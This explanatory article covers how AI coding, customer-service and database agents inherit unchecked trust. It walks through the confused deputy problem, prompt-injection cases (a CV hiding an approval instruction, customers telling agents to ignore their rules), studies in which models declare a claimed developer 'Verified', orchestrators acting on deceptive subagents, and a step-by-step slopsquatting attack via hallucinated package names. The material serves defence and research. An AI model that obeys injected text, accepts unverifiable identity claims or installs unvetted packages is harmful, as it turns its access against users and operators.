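# When AI tools inherit trust they cannot check: coding assistants, customer service agents and database assistants

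## What is a trust boundary, and what does it mean for an AI tool to inherit trust?

Companies now routinely connect AI language models to working systems. A coding assistant installs software on a developer's machine, a customer service agent changes account details and pays refunds, and a database assistant turns plain-English questions into queries and runs them. These tools often act on claims they cannot check, such as that a software package is the right one, that the person typing owns the account, or that the person asking is allowed to see the data. If the claim is false, the tool still acts on it, using its access to those systems. Computer security had terms for this kind of failure long before language models existed, and most of them still apply.

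### Boundaries, identity and permission

A trust boundary is a point in a system where data or requests pass from a less trusted part to a more trusted one, and where something should check them. At a pharmacy counter, for example, the pharmacist reads a customer's prescription, and may call the doctor, before handing over any medicine. MITRE's *CWE-501*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes the boundary as a line through a program, with untrusted data on one side and data that the program treats as trustworthy on the other. Validation code lets data cross the line safely. The entry's example of a violation is a web program that copies a username from an incoming request into its session record before checking that the visitor has logged in. Code that later reads the name from that record will tend to treat it as checked, even though it hasn't been.

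*Why do we call them trust boundaries?*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, links the word "trust" to the "trusted computing base", the set of functions on which everything else in a system depends. In this sense, trusting a component means relying on it, whether or not it deserves that reliance, so the word can mislead.

Authentication establishes who is making a request, as when a hotel guest shows her passport. Authorization determines whether that person or program may do what was requested. The guest's key opens room 412 but not room 413, even though her passport is genuine. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, warns that people often conflate the two and that this confusion is harmful with AI systems. A valid credential may identify exactly which AI system sent a request without establishing whether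 that system may take this action for this person.

### Agents, tool calls and injected instructions

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cooking assistant asked to find a healthy dinner recipe and order the ingredients. The assistant searches a recipe database, asks the user which dish they want, fetches the ingredient list, compares it with what is in the pantry and orders whatever is missing. At each step, the model chooses its next action based on the original request, the record of every action and result so far, and any notes from earlier sessions.

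A model acts outside itself through tool calls, which are requests that the model writes and the software around it executes. The software first gives the model a list of tools with a description of each. The model then writes a short structured message naming one tool and the values to use, such as "add to cart" and "tofu". An ordinary program reads the message and puts tofu in the cart, and the result is added to the text the model works from. Surapani and colleagues count looking things up as well as changing them as tool calls, because reading also needs permission. They also insist that a model's decision to call a tool is only a proposal, and that another part of the system must decide whether the call may go ahead.

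The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used standard for connecting AI models to tools and data sources. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* explains that it was created because every new data source needed its own custom connection. With MCP, a company that runs an online calendar can write one "server", a program that offers the calendar's functions in the standard form, and any assistant with a matching "client" can book meetings through it. The maintainers' July release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026) puts downloads of the main software kits at close to half a billion a month.

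A single MCP request can cross many trust boundaries. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, lists the participants: a user, a host application, one or more clients and servers, the authorization servers that issue credentials, and the databases or services behind them, often in different organisations. At each handover, one party relies on something that another should have checked. The July release tightened several handovers. For instance, if a response names the authorization server that issued it, the client must now check that name before acting on the response. Otherwise, a response from one authorization server might pass for another's.

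Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an outsider's instructions. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. An applicant hides a line in the CV that tells the model to approve it for interview, and the model may do so. This is indirect injection, because the attacker has no access to the system and only plants text that the model will read. In direct injection, the attacker types to the model, as when a customer tells a service agent to ignore its rules and explain the company's confidential pricing formula.

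Not every outside instruction is an attack. Siu and colleagues give the example of a recipe website that says to bake at 350°F. The site is unauthenticated, but the user wants the assistant to follow the instruction. The paper therefore counts an instruction as indirect injection only if it comes from an unauthenticated source and the resulting action doesn't serve the user's task. A language model cannot reliably make this distinction itself because of how it processes text.

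### The compiler that overwrote the bills

The classic account of a program misusing its rights on someone else's behalf is Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells a "nearly true story" from about 1977, set at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute. The compiler was stored in a directory called SYSX, and customers could name a file to receive its debugging output. Tymshare's engineers also had the compiler record statistics on which features of the programming language people used, in a file called STAT in the same directory. To allow this, they gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to files in its own directory.

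The billing records were also in SYSX, in a file called BILL. A customer learned the name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. When the compiler requested write access to BILL, the operating system checked the compiler's rights, found the license and opened the file. The debugging output overwrote the billing records, and Tymshare lost them.

The access check correctly found that the compiler had the right to write there, but no check covered the rights of the customer, who did not have permission.

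Much of Hardy's short paper explains why the obvious repairs fail. The compiler could refuse to write outside the customer's own directory, but customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse any file in SYSX, but the name SYSX did not exist when the programmers wrote that code, and some people had legitimate access to the directory. It could refuse BILL by name, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and someone would have to revise the compiler every time a new one appeared. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until the engineers added the license.

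Hardy traced the loss to the compiler having authority from two sources, the customer who ran it and the license, with no way to keep them apart. Tymshare added a system call that let a program "switch hats" and state which authority it was using. Some applications soon needed more than two hats. By then the rule for whether a program could open a file contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

His own solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and grants the right to use it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file, which he could do only if he had the right to use that file himself. The compiler would hold a separate capability for STAT. A file name alone, such as BILL, would then not be enough to open a file.

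### The condition in symbols

The compiler is a deputy in the sense of an official who acts with someone else's authority. A confused deputy is a program with legitimate authority that is led to use it for someone who does not have that authority. Gallo (2026), in *Proof-of-Continuity*, gives an exact version. Let *U* be the user and *D* the deputy, and let a privilege be a pair (*o*, *r*), an operation on a resource, such as writing to BILL. A confused deputy exists when:

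1. (*o*, *r*) ∉ Priv(*U*): the user lacks the privilege;
2. (*o*, *r*) ∈ Priv(*D*): the deputy has it;
3. *U* sends a request to *D*;
4. as a consequence of that request, *D* carries out (*o*, *r*).

Nothing here refers to malice or trickery. A customer who typed BILL by accident would have met all four conditions.

Read too literally, though, the definition includes legitimate actions. The customer had no right to write to STAT either, but running the compiler caused a write to STAT, as Tymshare intended. Under that reading, a bank teller who opens the vault to fetch a customer's own cash would also count as confused. Gallo avoids this problem by including in a person's privileges the operations they are entitled to cause, as well as those they can perform directly. The customer was entitled to cause a statistics entry but not a write to BILL. Gallo's approach also works for a shop's service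 agent: no customer can edit the shop's payment records, but a customer with a faulty kettle may well be entitled to cause a refund.

Siu and colleagues define the condition for AI agents in terms of access. The user has no permitted path to a resource, but the agent does and uses it to serve the user. In their example, a logged-in employee asks an assistant to list everyone's salary. The employee isn't allowed to open the personnel database, but the assistant is, so it runs the query. Authentication works in this example, since the system has correctly identified the employee.

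The confused deputy problem is worse for AI agents than for Hardy's compiler. Surapani and colleagues note that a compiler follows fixed rules, while an agent's choice of action is probabilistic and depends on how its input is worded. The authority behind an action may also be spread over a person, a company, several programs and an outside service, and the harmful request may arrive inside an email or a document, where nobody would expect a command. *Silent Egress*, a 2026 paper on agents that leak data after reading web pages, adds that Hardy's compiler mixed up whose authority it was using, whereas an agent may be working for the right person but be wrong about what that person wanted. David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning that designers can reduce the risk but cannot remove it.

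### Inherited trust

A component inherits trust when it acts on an assurance or authority from another part of the system without evidence of its own. An assurance is a statement that the component accepts as true, such as "this visitor has logged in". Authority is a set of rights, such as those of the developer whose machine the component runs on.

Inheriting trust is normal and usually harmless. A bank's back office does not ask for a customer's passport again after the branch has seen it, and no large system could run if every part rechecked everything. Problems arise when the earlier check never happened or covered something else. Language models are particularly vulnerable to these problems. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) attributes this to training, which generally does not teach them to question the authority of whoever sends them an instruction.

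Any such failure has four parts:

1. A claim arrives, openly or by implication.
2. A component accepts it, meaning that it goes on to its next step as though the claim were true.
3. Some authority acts on it, usually one that the source of the claim does not have.
4. An authoritative record exists that could have checked it.

At Tymshare, the customer implicitly claimed permission to write to the named file. The compiler accepted the claim, and its home files license gave it the authority to write there. The operating system would have refused the request if it had checked its record of the customer's rights.

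A coding assistant relies on the claim that a named package exists and is the right one for the job. That claim may come from the model's own output, a file in the project or a web page. The assistant issues an install command, and the package's code runs with the developer's permissions. A package registry, the public store from which developers install packages by name, records who published the package and when. A company may also have its own list of approved packages.

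A person in a chat tells a customer service agent that they own an account or are due a refund. The agent accepts the claim and calls a tool that works through a service account, which belongs to a program and often has broad rights. The contact details and orders in the company's customer records could have confirmed or refuted the claim.

Someone who asks a database assistant a question is usually making an implicit claim that they may see the answer. The model writes a query, and the assistant runs it over its own connection to the database. The authoritative record is the database's permissions for the person asking, which can include row-level security, a rule that limits which rows of a table each user can see or change.

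The fourth part works only if the model cannot influence the record. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, considers an agent that can pay refunds. Software can check that the account number in a tool call has the right format, but an attacker's account number would pass the same check. If the program then pays whichever account the model named, the model has supplied both the action and the fact meant to justify it. Mellafe Zuvic therefore argues that the list of valid accounts should come from the operator, with no model output feeding into it. Injected text can then change the account the model proposes, but not the list used to check it.

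### Where the confused deputy fits, and where it is a stretch

The four conditions fit the service agent and the database assistant exactly when either uses its own access rights on behalf of a stranger. The stranger cannot reset someone else's password or read the salary table, but the tool can, and it does so when the stranger asks. This holds whether the system has identified the stranger correctly, as in the salary example, or has mistaken the stranger for the account's owner, as when a support assistant let strangers into Instagram accounts. In the formula, *U* is whoever actually sent the request.

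A coding assistant that installs an outsider's package fits the definition of a confused deputy only loosely. If *U* is the developer, the first condition fails, because developers may install what they like on their own machines. If *U* is the outsider who published the package, the first two conditions hold, but the outsider may never have sent the assistant anything beyond putting the package in a public store. One can call the package's name a kind of request, and *DelegateGuard* (2026) uses the term broadly, for any agent that is induced by text it reads to use a person's authority for another party or purpose. MITRE's *CWE-441*, the catalogue's entry on confused deputies, shows that such a broad definition could cover almost any flaw that an active attacker exploits, since the vulnerable program always had the right to do what the attacker made it do.

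The two cases need different remedies. If the database assistant ran each query with only the asker's rights, the salary query would fail. The same rule would not help the developer, who has the right to run the install command and lacks only reliable knowledge of what is in the package.

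## Why can a language model not check the claims it is given?

When someone tells a support assistant "I own this account", the model usually lacks the facts to determine whether the claim is true. Models also can't reliably distinguish instructions from material they should only read, which is why prompt injection works. Better training reduces this confusion, but it doesn't give the model the facts it needs to verify who is typing.

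### One stream of text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words turned into numbers. Before a support assistant answers, the software around it joins the company's rules, the conversation so far and any documents or tool results into one long sequence. Markers label each part as coming from the company, the user or a tool, but the markers are tokens too. The model predicts the next token, adds it to the sequence and repeats. Models learn in training to treat the parts differently, but nothing in the calculation enforces this, so a sentence labelled as a tool result can affect the output just as a user's order would.

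Databases once had a similar problem, called SQL injection, which engineers solved with parameterised queries. Suppose a shop's website lets staff search for orders by surname. If the program pastes the surname into a line of SQL, the language of database queries, someone can type a fragment of SQL instead of a name and change what the query does. With a parameterised query, the program sends the database a query with a blank for the surname and supplies the surname separately. The database interprets the query without using the surname, so it treats whatever the person types only as a name to search for.

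David C argued in the December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that a prompt has no such blank, because inside a language model "there is only ever 'next token'". Developers try to detect injection attempts, train models to rank instructions above data, and mark which text is data. In his view, all three methods try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that has none, so he expects some risk to remain. He advises developers to consider whether a language model suits a system that cannot tolerate that risk. He also fears a repeat of SQL injection, which peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on SQL and few had defences. Safer defaults came only after a decade of breaches. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) similarly describes labels and written warnings as useful engineering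 that creates no hard security boundary.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how much labels affect a model's internal activity. They labelled the same passages of web text as system text, user text, the model's own reasoning, its answer, and tool output. They then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify a passage's label from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were identical, the probe could learn only the effect of the label. When they ran it on real conversations, it responded to style as well. In four models, text that sounded like a user scored 76% to 88% as user text even under a tool label.

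The confusion also predicted whether attacks succeeded. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out a private file, the success rate rose from 2% for those the probe rated least like user text to 70% for those it rated most like user text. The later a passage came in the sequence, the less it registered as system text, and inserting system labels made no difference.

These four models have between 20 and 120 billion parameters, and the paper leaves larger ones to future work. The learned line may well be firmer in the strongest current models. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), early attacks could be as simple as adding instructions to a Wikipedia page, and models have since become less vulnerable to them. Most of the attacks on ChatGPT that OpenAI knows of fail because safety training makes the model refuse.

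The attacks that still work look more like confidence tricks. OpenAI describes an email that outside researchers reported in 2025. It mixed plausible office business with a claim that the assistant was fully authorized to process employee records, and it worked in half of the tests. Filters that sort incoming text into safe and malicious usually miss such messages, because spotting one means detecting a lie, "often without necessary context".

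### When reading perfectly is not enough

A model that never mistakes data for an instruction could still be deceived by a false claim. For example, a shop's customer might write that she has a new email address and ask for her password reset link to be sent there. The shop wants its assistant to accept requests from customers, and this one arrives through the proper channel with no hidden text. But someone who knew only the customer's name could have written the same message. Words support a claim only to the extent that an impostor would find them harder to produce than the real customer would, and anyone can type "I am the owner". An order number would help only if something checked that it matched the shop's records.

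*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) gives the example of an emailed request for a travel refund that says the department head has approved it. The refund should depend on whether the department head did approve it. A defence that stopped the agent from relying on anything in the email would also block refunds with genuine approval.

They turn this into a short proof. Let *w*⁺ be a state of the world in which the department head approved the refund, and *w*⁻ one in which an attacker invented the approval. Let *O*(*w*) be everything the agent has to go on in state *w*, including the results of any checks. Suppose that *O*(*w*⁺) = *O*(*w*⁻). The agent's choice can depend only on what it observes, so it pays with the same probability *p* in both states. Then:

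P(pays in *w*⁻) + P(refuses in *w*⁺) = *p* + (1 − *p*) = 1

At least one of the two errors therefore has a probability of a half or more. An agent that always pays in this situation pays the fraudster, and one that always refuses turns away the honest employee. The derivation doesn't depend on the model's intelligence, so a more capable model would do no better on this pair.

The "always" in the paper's title goes further than the theorem, which applies only where the two states look the same to the agent. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that such pairs need not exist in every deployment. If a trusted verifier correctly tells the agent whether the approval is genuine, the observations differ and the theorem no longer applies. They argue informally that the ambiguity will persist, because an attacker can invent endless situations and each method of verification covers only some of them.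 That argument is persuasive for an email assistant with broad discretion, but much less so for a refund tool, where one approval record could show whether the approval is genuine.

Real fraudulent requests also often contain signs of fraud, such as an odd phrase or an implausible story, and a better model will catch more of these requests. OpenAI expects a "maximally intelligent" model to resist such deception better than a human agent could. This is compatible with the theorem, which concerns only messages that contain no such signs.

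To test existing defences, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian wrote 4,200 pairs of office emails, each pair differing in a single clause. One version claimed the assistant already had authority to reply, while the other said something neutral, such as that an automated reply would be fine. Two of Meta's classifiers for detecting prompt injection scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the versions apart, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The classifiers saw only the email, but whether the assistant had authority depended on what its user had asked for.

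The same paper tested an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, and a version of it trained to resist injection. The user had asked only for a summary, so the assistant should not have sent anything. The ordinary model replied to 54.0% of the emails that claimed authority and 49.8% of the neutral ones. The version with the extra training replied to 88.2% and 85.1%, respectively. The small gap between the two kinds of email suggests that both models were too ready to reply, whether or not an email claimed authority. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that false claims fool models, but better evidence that training a model to resist injected instructions doesn't teach it what its user has permitted.

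More context can help. In a further test, a user gave an agent a limited job, and a colleague later asked for something outside it. With no earlier requests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out 29.9% of these out-of-scope requests, and GPT-5.4 carried out 36.2%. After a history of legitimate requests, which gave the models a better idea of what the job covered, the rates fell to 7.0% and 24.5%. But the researchers point out that an attacker who takes part in the early exchanges could shape that idea too.

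### A test that the model wrote and marked

A model that can't verify a person from what they say might try asking questions. Banks do this over the telephone, and it works to some extent because the bank already has the answers. *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer* (Abbas and Xu, 2026) examines what happens when a model asks questions without having any answers on file.

The researchers used ChatGPT, Claude, Qwen3.7-Plus and Mistral Medium 3.5 through their ordinary chat interfaces, and ran Llama 3.2, a model from 2024, on a Windows computer. With the four hosted models, they first claimed to have been on the team that originally developed the model and asked whether it could verify this from the conversation alone. They then asked the model for ten questions that would separate an original developer from an ordinary user. They prepared their answers outside the model being tested, using public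 documentation and detailed engineering explanations. Finally, they asked for a verdict of "Verified", "Not Verified" or "Cannot Verify". They never supplied a password, an employee record or any other credential. They put Llama through a longer version of the same sequence.

All five models rejected the bare claim, but they diverged after that:

| Model | Wrote a test? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | No | Cannot verify |
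| ChatGPT | Yes | Cannot verify |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | Yes | Verified |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | Yes | Verified |
| Llama 3.2 | Yes | Accepted the claim |

Claude refused on the grounds that it had nothing to check the answers against. ChatGPT set questions but said that good answers would show knowledge, not identity. Mistral asked about an undisclosed dataset and private deployment details, among other things, although it could not tell a true answer from a plausible one. Qwen greeted the researcher as a member of the original team and offered to help with the codebase. Llama gave no formal verdict but described the researcher as its original developer. It also claimed to see details of its own servers, some of which did not match the Windows machine it was running on.

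Abbas and Xu call such a test a "model-issued pseudo-credential". The same model wrote the questions, decided what a good answer looked like and judged the person's identity. Harder questions wouldn't have helped, because the person could have got convincing answers to those too from public documents, a colleague or another model.

The false verdicts had little immediate effect. When the researchers asked Qwen and Mistral whether "Verified" status changed what they would disclose or which tools they could use, both said it did not. Llama kept refusing to reveal server names and passwords. This evidence is mostly the models' own descriptions of their limits, though, and no model in the study had real tools to misuse. The study also covers only one protocol and five models and reports no repeat runs, so it cannot show how often any of them would behave this way. It does show that a model can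 correctly state that it can't authenticate someone and then, a few messages later, declare them verified anyway.

The verdict becomes dangerous when other software relies on it. If an application saves a summary of the conversation that includes the words "developer, verified", a later step may treat the summary as established fact, even though no check took place. Abbas and Xu did not observe this happening, but they recommend that an application store each role with a record of who issued it and when it expires, in fields that no generated text can change.

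### What a proven name does and does not settle

A claim of identity can also be a label that the software displays beside a message. *Caging the Agents* (2026), a proposal for securing AI agents in healthcare, describes a test by Shapira and colleagues in which an impostor took over an agent by changing a display name across chat channels. A large experiment on agents that delegate work to other agents suggests that the obvious remedy, proving that the names are genuine, can backfire.

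In such a system, one model, the orchestrator, divides a job among several subagents and decides whose results to use. The software that runs them, the harness, shows the orchestrator a label for each subagent. The label may give the model's name, its tier (a powerful model or a cheaper one) or whether the model belongs to the orchestrator's family. In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) built 1,890 tasks around dangers such as a malicious add-on or a web page with hidden instructions. In each task, one of four subagents had private instructions to ignore the danger, go along with the attack or seek more authority, while the other three served the user. The researchers hid the labels, showed true ones or swapped them. They tested eight orchestrator models, some in more than one of three harnesses, and collected 27,826 valid runs.

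In one run, a user asked for more disk space, and the tool available for the job would delete every cache directory on the machine. An outside model was falsely labeled as part of the orchestrator's own model family. The orchestrator let that model run the tool and assigned the real family member only to inspect the script. Another subagent checked the work after the files were deleted.

Orchestrators obtained the risky subagent's answer in 25.9% of tasks when family labels were true and in 74.6% when the labels were reversed. The labels may not account for all of that increase, because in the paper's examples the models behind the labels change too. The effect on actions was smaller, with the system acting on the risky answer in 18.1% of tasks with true labels and 25.3% with reversed labels. Even when another subagent contradicted the risky answer, orchestrators still acted on it in 72.0%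 of cases on average.

Mao and colleagues then tried three defences with one orchestrator, Minimax-M3. They hid the labels, attested them (proved to the orchestrator that they were genuine), or forced a check before any change to the workspace. Another AI model scored the harm at the end of each run, and its scores agreed fairly well with expert judgements on a sample of 96 runs. Higher scores are worse:

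| Harness | No defence | Labels hidden | Labels attested | Check before acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 17.6 | 18.1 | 24.1 | 17.3 |
| OpenClaw | 16.7 | 14.4 | 16.9 | 17.7 |
| Pi | 20.6 | 22.1 | 23.4 | 21.6 |

Attesting the labels raised final harm in all three harnesses, although the 0.2-point rise in OpenClaw is too small to mean much. According to the paper, harm rose because attestation keeps the label in view and makes it more credible. In Pi, however, attested labels improved most of the other measures, such as how often the orchestrator missed a danger.

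Hiding the labels did best overall. It improved 20 of the 24 scores (eight per harness), but final harm still rose slightly in two of the three harnesses. Forcing a check first had mixed results and raised the time per task in OpenCode from 153 to 341 seconds.

Attestation did poorly on these tasks because it confirmed that a subagent's name was genuine, while the danger lay in the subagent's private instructions, which its name doesn't reveal. This result doesn't count against verifying customers, because account ownership is a matter of identity, which a sound login establishes.

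### Fixed permissions and changing trust

*SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), a December 2025 survey by Shi, Du and colleagues, attributes many of these failures to one cause, a mismatch between trust and authorization. A conventional system checks a program's identity once and gives it a fixed set of permissions. That is reasonable if the program always behaves the same way, but an agent's behaviour depends on what it has just read. An agent with permission to read email may use it to summarise meeting notes. If it then reads a malicious message, it becomes less trustworthy but keeps the same permission, which it may use to collect password reset links.

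The survey divides an agent's work into belief (what it takes to be true), intention (what it plans to do) and permission (what the system lets it do). It proposes allowing an action only if trust exceeds risk by some margin:

(*T*_B × *T*_I) / *R*_P ≥ *θ*

Here *T*_B is trust in the agent's beliefs, based on where the information came from, how confident the model is and whether it is consistent. *T*_I is trust in the plan, including the tools it uses. *R*_P is the risk of the action, the highest of its scores for confidentiality, irreversibility and how far the damage could spread. The threshold *θ* is usually above 1.

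In one of the survey's examples, an agent reads an advertisement with a hidden instruction to transfer money. Web content scores 0.1 as a source, and multiplying this by 0.9 for accurate reading gives a *T*_B of 0.09. The plan scores 0.3 because the user was only browsing, and the risk is 1.0. The ratio is 0.027, far below the threshold of 1.5, so the system stops and asks the user to confirm.

The example works mainly because Shi and colleagues chose the numbers. They acknowledge that finding reliable measures of a model's confidence that an attacker cannot fake remains an open problem. Trust scores also cannot exceed 1, so an action with a risk of 1.0 can never reach a ratio of 1.5. Even a transfer that the account's owner logged in and explicitly ordered would fail the same test as the advertisement. A bank might be happy to confirm every transfer, but then the trust scores would make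 no difference to the decision.

The survey also includes a proof that no program can always determine in advance whether an arbitrary agent will break its permissions. In the proof, an agent simulates another program and performs a forbidden deletion only if that program eventually stops. A program that could always predict whether such an agent will break its permissions could therefore determine whether any given program will ever stop. This is the halting problem, which mathematicians have long known no general method can solve.

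This rules out certifying every agent beforehand. The same limit applies to ordinary software, but operating systems control it without predicting what it will do, by checking each request as it arrives. Tymshare's system could have refused to open the billing file without predicting what the compiler would do, and per-call authorization applies the same idea to tool calls.

The mismatch explains indirect prompt injection well, because the agent becomes less trustworthy partway through a task. It is less useful for explaining impostors, because the survey gives the highest trust to "authenticated user prompts", which assumes the user's identity has already been verified. A support assistant still has to decide whether a stranger owns the account they claim. The mismatch also doesn't fit the earlier salary example, in which the employee had logged in properly and no outsider had tampered with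 anything the assistant read. The assistant was as trustworthy at the end of the conversation as at the start, but its access to the personnel database had been too broad for that employee all along.

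## How does a coding assistant come to install a package nobody vouched for?

A coding assistant can go wrong even when it has no more access than its user. It often has little evidence to judge a package by except the package's name, which is less reliable than it seems.

### What a package name proves

Programmers build most software out of packages, bundles of code that other people have written and shared. Someone who wants to edit images in Python types "pip install pillow". A program called a package manager looks up that name on PyPI, the public registry for Python, and installs whatever it finds there. JavaScript programmers do the same with npm, the name of both a registry and its package manager.

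A registry guarantees that a name is unique, so everyone who asks for Pillow gets the same project, but it doesn't guarantee that the publisher is honest or that the package does what its name suggests. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, points out that anyone with an email address can publish on PyPI or npm, and that neither registry reviews first-time uploads. Similarly, only one party can hold a given web address, but an address with a bank's name in it may not belong to the bank.

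npm offers a little more through scoped names, which begin with the name of an account or organisation. Only people with publishing rights in the @opentelemetry scope can add a package to it. PyPI has no scopes, and npm doesn't require them.

Wrong package names turn up in official instructions too. In *npx Confusion*, a post for the security company Aikido, Eriksen describes running a command from the documentation of MikroORM, a database toolkit. The command failed because nobody had published the package it named. If an outsider had claimed the name, npm would have shown only a prompt to confirm that it was OK to proceed, which does not distinguish malware from a legitimate tool, and Eriksen would have pressed "y".

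### Misspelled, private and invented names

Attackers were exploiting package names long before language models wrote code. In typosquatting, they register a name a letter or two away from a popular one and wait for someone to mistype. "How I hacked into Apple, Microsoft and dozens of other companies", published in 2021 by the security researcher Alex Birsan, described another attack called dependency confusion. An outsider publishes a package on a public registry under the same name as a company's private package, and a package manager may silently fetch the outsider's version.

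Language models are a new source of wrong package names. A package hallucination is a model's reference to a software package that does not exist. Slopsquatting means registering such a name so that people or agents who follow the model's suggestion install the package. Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation coined the word in April 2025 from "AI slop" and "typosquatting", according to *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui, 2026).

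One of Churilov's examples began with a request for a tool that draws a diagram of a database. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested converting the database's structure with @dbml/sql-to-dbml, a package that does not exist. No harm could follow, because the @dbml scope already belongs to someone else. With an unscoped name, an attack would go like this:

1. The attacker puts many programming questions to one or more models and collects the package names in the answers.
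2. The attacker looks up each name and registers malicious packages under some of the missing ones.
3. Weeks or months later, a developer asks the same model, or a related one, a similar question.
4. The model invents the same name again and puts it in an install command or in the program itself.
5. The developer, or an agent working for the developer, runs the command. The package manager finds the name and installs the package.
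6. The attacker's code runs with the developer's permissions.

The attacker never contacts the developer and needs no special access to the model. Churilov estimates that a sweep like the one in step 1 costs about $1,160 in model fees. Before step 2, the install command would have failed, which protected the developer. After it, the same command succeeds, which looks like confirmation that the name was right.

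### How often models invent a name

The usual baseline for how often models invent package names is *We Have a Package for You!*, which Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues presented at USENIX Security in 2025. They generated 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code with 16 models released between mid-2023 and mid-2024. On average, 5.2% of package references from commercial models and 21.7% from open-source models were invented. The samples contained 205,474 different invented names.

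An attacker needs package names that come up more than once, preferably in more than one model. As Churilov reports, 81% of the names in the 2025 paper each came from only one model, so an attacker who registered one at random would usually reach only that model's users.

In April 2026, Churilov put the same 39,969 questions to five newer models. About half the questions came from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and a language model wrote the rest. They are split evenly between Python and JavaScript. Churilov asked each model each question once and got 199,840 answers, with five missing.

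Churilov extracted package names from the install commands and import statements and looked them up on the live registries in November. A name counted as missing only if two separate lookup methods failed to find it in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. If someone had created the package after the model gave its answer, the name still counted as invented.

A package's name can differ from the name programmers use to import it. Pillow's users, for example, correctly write "import PIL". Earlier versions of the paper counted many such imports as invented packages. The November revision removes them from the count and checks the live registries, which lowered every model's rate of invented packages by about a fifth from the earlier figures, which still circulate.

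| Model | Invented share of package mentions | Answers with an invented name | Python mentions | JavaScript mentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% | 4.38% | 2.04% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% | 5.13% | 1.67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% | 5.64% | 2.74% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% | 5.51% | 2.93% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% | 5.95% | 2.67% |

The commercial models have hardly improved on GPT-4 Turbo, the best model in the 2025 paper, which invented 3.59% of its package references. The large gap between commercial and open models has closed, at least for DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model in the group. Smaller open models that people run on their own computers may still do much worse. GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate of invented packages per mention but the lowest per answer, because it gave no usable code for 31.5% of the questions.

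Every model had a higher rate of invented package names in Python than in JavaScript, the reverse of the 2024 pattern. Churilov suggests that Python's looser naming conventions leave more room for plausible mistakes, but didn't test this. Questions written by a language model also led to more invented names than questions from Stack Overflow.

The five models invented 2,282 different package names, including 104 that all five invented. A package registered under one of those 104 names could reach users of models from four companies. Churilov thinks shared training data explains some of the overlap, as when tutorials refer to a package by an informal name. More than half of the 104 are one character away from a real package's name, so slopsquatting and typosquatting often target the same names.

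The models in this test answered from memory and couldn't search the web, look up package names or try an install. A coding agent may be able to do all of these, so these rates can't be assumed to apply to agents. The questions have also been public since January 2025, and if the newer models trained on them, the rates would be too low. Each model answered each question only once, so the study can't show how often a model would repeat an invented name if asked again.

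Hillah and colleagues got a very different result. They gave six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a small open model from Meta, 189 tasks from BigCodeBench, a benchmark of realistic Python problems. None of the 1,134 resulting programs imported a package that didn't exist. The tasks mostly use mainstream libraries, which models handle well. On 100 other prompts that called for obscure or made-up libraries, 244 of the 600 programs contained an invented import. Some of those prompts nearly gave the model the invented name, so this result doesn't show how often the problem occurs in ordinary use. But the contrast suggests that the subject of the question matters far more than the choice of model, and that developers working with new or obscure tools face most of the risk.

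### How many invented names get registered

On April 29, 2026, Churilov told PyPI's security team and a security company which names all five models had invented, intending to keep the names private. The next day, the full list went by mistake into a public code repository, where it stayed until November 7. Churilov used the accident to test whether publishing a list attracts attackers, in which case they should register the published names more often than the others.

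Publishing the package names did not detectably increase registrations. By November, someone had registered 1 of the 104 published names (1.0%) and 24 of the 2,178 unpublished ones (1.1%). In the main comparison, which matched names for length and for how often models produced them, someone had registered 0 of 87 published names and 2 of 101 unpublished ones. With groups this small, the study could have detected only a large increase, from 1% to about 10%. Few people may have seen the list, since one archive that contained it had 20 downloads. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that publishing such lists is safe, though it rules out a rush to register the names.

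Researchers and defenders also register invented names, sometimes to keep attackers from getting them, so a registration is not necessarily an attack. Of the 25 packages, one carried malware, and npm removed it. Two were empty, and the publisher of one of these described it as a name reservation. Churilov did not inspect the files of the other 22.

The models also suggested at least 23 names, 13 on npm and 10 on PyPI, that had hosted malicious packages the registries later removed. Typosquatters may have picked many of those names to exploit human mistakes, but the models still recommend them.

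These figures allow a rough estimate of how often an answer leads to a registered package. Let *g* be the share of answers with an invented name, about 0.03 in the table, and *r* the share of invented names that someone registered within six months, 25/2,282 or about 0.011. Then:

*g* × *r* ≈ 0.03 × 0.011 ≈ 0.00033

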